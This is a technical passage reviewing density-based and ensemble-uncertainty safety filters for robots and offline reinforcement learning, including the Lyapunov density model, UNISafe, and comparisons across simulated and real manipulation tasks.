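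The corresponding guarantee for a plain density limit holds only up to the planning horizon. So the theory supports the look-ahead in principle, but it can't be used to certify a particular robot.

### Hopper, lunar lander and glucose

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

| Task | State and action coordinates | Recorded transitions | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 + 3 | 8.5 million | hop to one of five positions |
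| Lunar lander | 8 + 2 | 1.65 million | land on one of two pads |
| Glucose | 2 + 1 | 1 million | hold blood glucose near 140 |

At each step, the controller sampled 1,024 random actions (8,000 for the lander), predicted their outcomes with a learned dynamics model, and took the best action that met the limit. If none did, a backup policy chose the action. The comparison methods limited either the flow's density or the variance of five dynamics models, or had no limit.

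The Lyapunov density model performed best on all three tasks over five random seeds, with each method using its own best threshold. The density and ensemble limits also improved on the controller with no limit, which rarely succeeded.

The results depended heavily on the threshold, which the researchers set as a percentile of the recorded pairs' scores. In their example runs, at the 0th percentile the hopper exploited errors in the model and fell. At the 50th it hopped to its target, and at the 100th it stayed within the data by standing still. A 50th-percentile threshold, which half of the recorded pairs fail, is far stricter than the first-percentile thresholds common in alarms. Finding the best threshold required trials in the simulator.

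Two details of the set-up favoured the new method. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the plain density limit took no account of later steps. Where a hopper or lander episode ended early, the researchers also replaced the flow's density with a value well below any in the data. This gave the Lyapunov density model information about where falls and crashes happen, while the density baseline used the flow's own output. Early endings also counted as failures in the evaluation. The new method still performed best in the glucose task, where they made no such replacement, so the look-ahead itself probably helps.

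### An uncertainty score inside a safety filter

Seo and colleagues combine a similar look-ahead with an explicit notion of failure. Their filter, UNISafe, works with a world model's current code z and its predicted next code z′. A learned margin ℓ(z) is negative for visible failures, such as a toppled block. Leaving out the discount, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability defines the safety value as

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)).

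This is the Lyapunov backup with the signs reversed. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible. UNISafe replaces ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where u measures the uncertainty of the predicted step, ε is a conformally calibrated threshold and κ is a positive constant. A prediction with uncertainty above ε then counts as a failure, and V is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid failure.

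The filter predicts the result of each action the task policy proposes. If V stays above a small margin, the robot takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest V.

A Lyapunov density model covers every density limit at once, so an engineer can change the limit c without retraining. UNISafe builds ε into the margin, so changing ε requires a new value function. But UNISafe also avoids failures that are common in the data, which a pure density limit would allow.

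### What an ensemble measures

UNISafe computes its uncertainty score from five or ten networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the next code. Each network outputs a Gaussian with its own mean and spread. The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture of these Gaussians minus their average entropy.

Take two networks that predict one coordinate with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance d apart. The score is then

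ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)).

If the networks agree, the score is zero however large σ is. If their means are 4σ apart, it is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69.

A density measures how often the data contain pairs similar to a given state-action pair, while disagreement between networks indicates whether the data determine that pair's outcome. The walker's foot strikes are common but unpredictable, so the networks may all learn the same wide spread, in which case density would be high and disagreement low. The plain variance of all the predictions would be high there and might cause false alarms. A slightly faster stride that obeys the same physics could have low density, but the ensemble would accept it because every network predicts it well.

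Seo and colleagues compared the scores on a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and chooses among three turning rates. The car fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres from a centre line, and none of the 1,000 recorded drives does so. Because the simulator is simple, they could compute which states are truly safe and check each learned safety value against the result.

| Uncertainty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught | Balanced accuracy |
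|---|---|---|---|
| Spline flow on code and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Spline flow on code alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Total variance of the ensemble | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble disagreement, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The flow came within 0.02 of the ensemble, although it missed 13 per cent of the unsafe states and the ensemble missed only 5 per cent. Leaving the action out of the flow's inputs made its result 0.15 worse, and moving the ensemble's threshold made the ensemble's result 0.23 worse. On this task, the inputs and the calibration mattered much more than the choice between a flow and an ensemble.

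### Pulling a block from a stack

In the second, harder simulated task, a robot arm using images from two cameras had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Training used 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
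| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| With spline flow | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| With total variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| With ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

Adding the flow's density cut the failure rate from 0.30 to 0.24, but the success rate also fell slightly because more attempts ran out of time. Ensemble disagreement improved both rates. Total variance had the lowest failure rate, but mainly because the robot often did nothing useful.

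With 1,000 attempts per filter, the gap between 0.24 and 0.20 is about twice its standard error. That error doesn't include variation between training runs, so the ensemble's lead is likely but not certain.

Seo and colleagues attribute the flow's weaker result to the difficulty of modelling likelihood in a high-dimensional code. The code here had 1,536 coordinates, compared with 544 for the car. The kind of data may also matter, because 1,024 of the coordinates represent 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each, and such discrete values can cause density spikes. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a flow would perform on 23 joint angles, velocities and torques.

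The ensemble version of UNISafe was also tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga. In replays of 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that guards only against known failures.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone where a simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. A joint density over position and steering would probably miss this change too, as it would miss a slippery floor under the walker.

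Their own filter measures the world model's prediction error as the distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the observed image. It uses recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value inside that ball. In the slippery zone the errors rose sharply, and the filter steered away in time.

Cao and Bansal replayed failed attempts on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, while feeding the world model outdated images. Their filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best competing filter. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, an action unlike the training data. It also had the lowest failure rate in a simulated task with altered timing, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive. It becomes conservative only after at least one bad prediction,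 whereas a density or ensemble score can flag a problem before the first step.

Filters that work on codes also can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one with the same code. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect by grouping similar codes and actions into cells. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard, it must refuse every safe transition that shares a cell with a hazard. In their visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels put the fewest safe transitions in cells with hazards. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions at the same guaranteed rate of missed hazards.

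### Scoring predicted consequences

Scoring only the state that an action leads to takes less computation than scoring a whole trajectory. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026) train a policy to prefer actions whose predicted next state has high density. They add noise to recorded states during training so that the policy also learns to return from unfamiliar ones. An autoencoder predicts the next state and gives a bound on its density, and a clipping threshold keeps the policy from favouring ever denser states.

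Unlike a reward penalty, this term enters only the policy's objective, so the value function does not account for penalties at later steps. The term would allow the walker's long stride, because the next step has E = 2 and the problem occurs one step after that.

Averaged over 15 D4RL datasets and four seeds, the method scored 89.0, compared with 86.2 for the next best. When the researchers pushed the robots off balance with the largest pushes, the method scored 89.1 on the walker and the older correction method OSR-10 scored 88.6, but OSR-10 led on the hopper by 94.7 to 89.5. These gaps are smaller than the effect of tuning. With density-term weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the method scored 101.6, 108.6, 100.0 and 104.7 on the walker. This irregular pattern suggests noise of several points, and Jiang and colleagues used the best weight for each robot.

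Other methods follow density along a whole imagined trajectory. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up estimated changes in density and uses the total to control where a value estimate replaces the rest of the trajectory. The total is a relative proxy, not an exact likelihood, because the trajectories come from a stochastic world model, not from the flow-like field used to estimate the changes.

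*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) builds directly on the Lyapunov density model. Its agent is a Transformer that predicts actions and, with an autoencoder, future states. Before acting, the agent generates several possible trajectories, finds the lowest density of any state-action pair in each, and keeps the trajectory where that value is highest. This is the min-max formula with a handful of samples in place of the minimum. A segment of the chosen trajectory becomes a prompt for a second round of generation, which selects the prompt the agent finally acts on, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout.

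The theory allows for random outcomes by averaging over next states, so the average can hide a small chance of reaching a very rare state. The densities come from the agent's own model, so an error in that model affects both the imagined trajectory and its score.

On 12 simulated navigation tasks, the method lowered the average cost of an agent trained with cost labels from 1.18 to 0.90 times the permitted amount, with almost the same reward. Han and colleagues attribute the lower costs to the recorded data, in which expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions. With data from a half-trained policy, the share of walker episodes that ended early fell from 54 to 46 per cent, but every hopper episode still ended early. Imagining 100 trajectories instead of 5 could reduce the reward, because the selection then favoured extremely common behaviour, just as the strictest threshold left the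 earlier hopper standing still.
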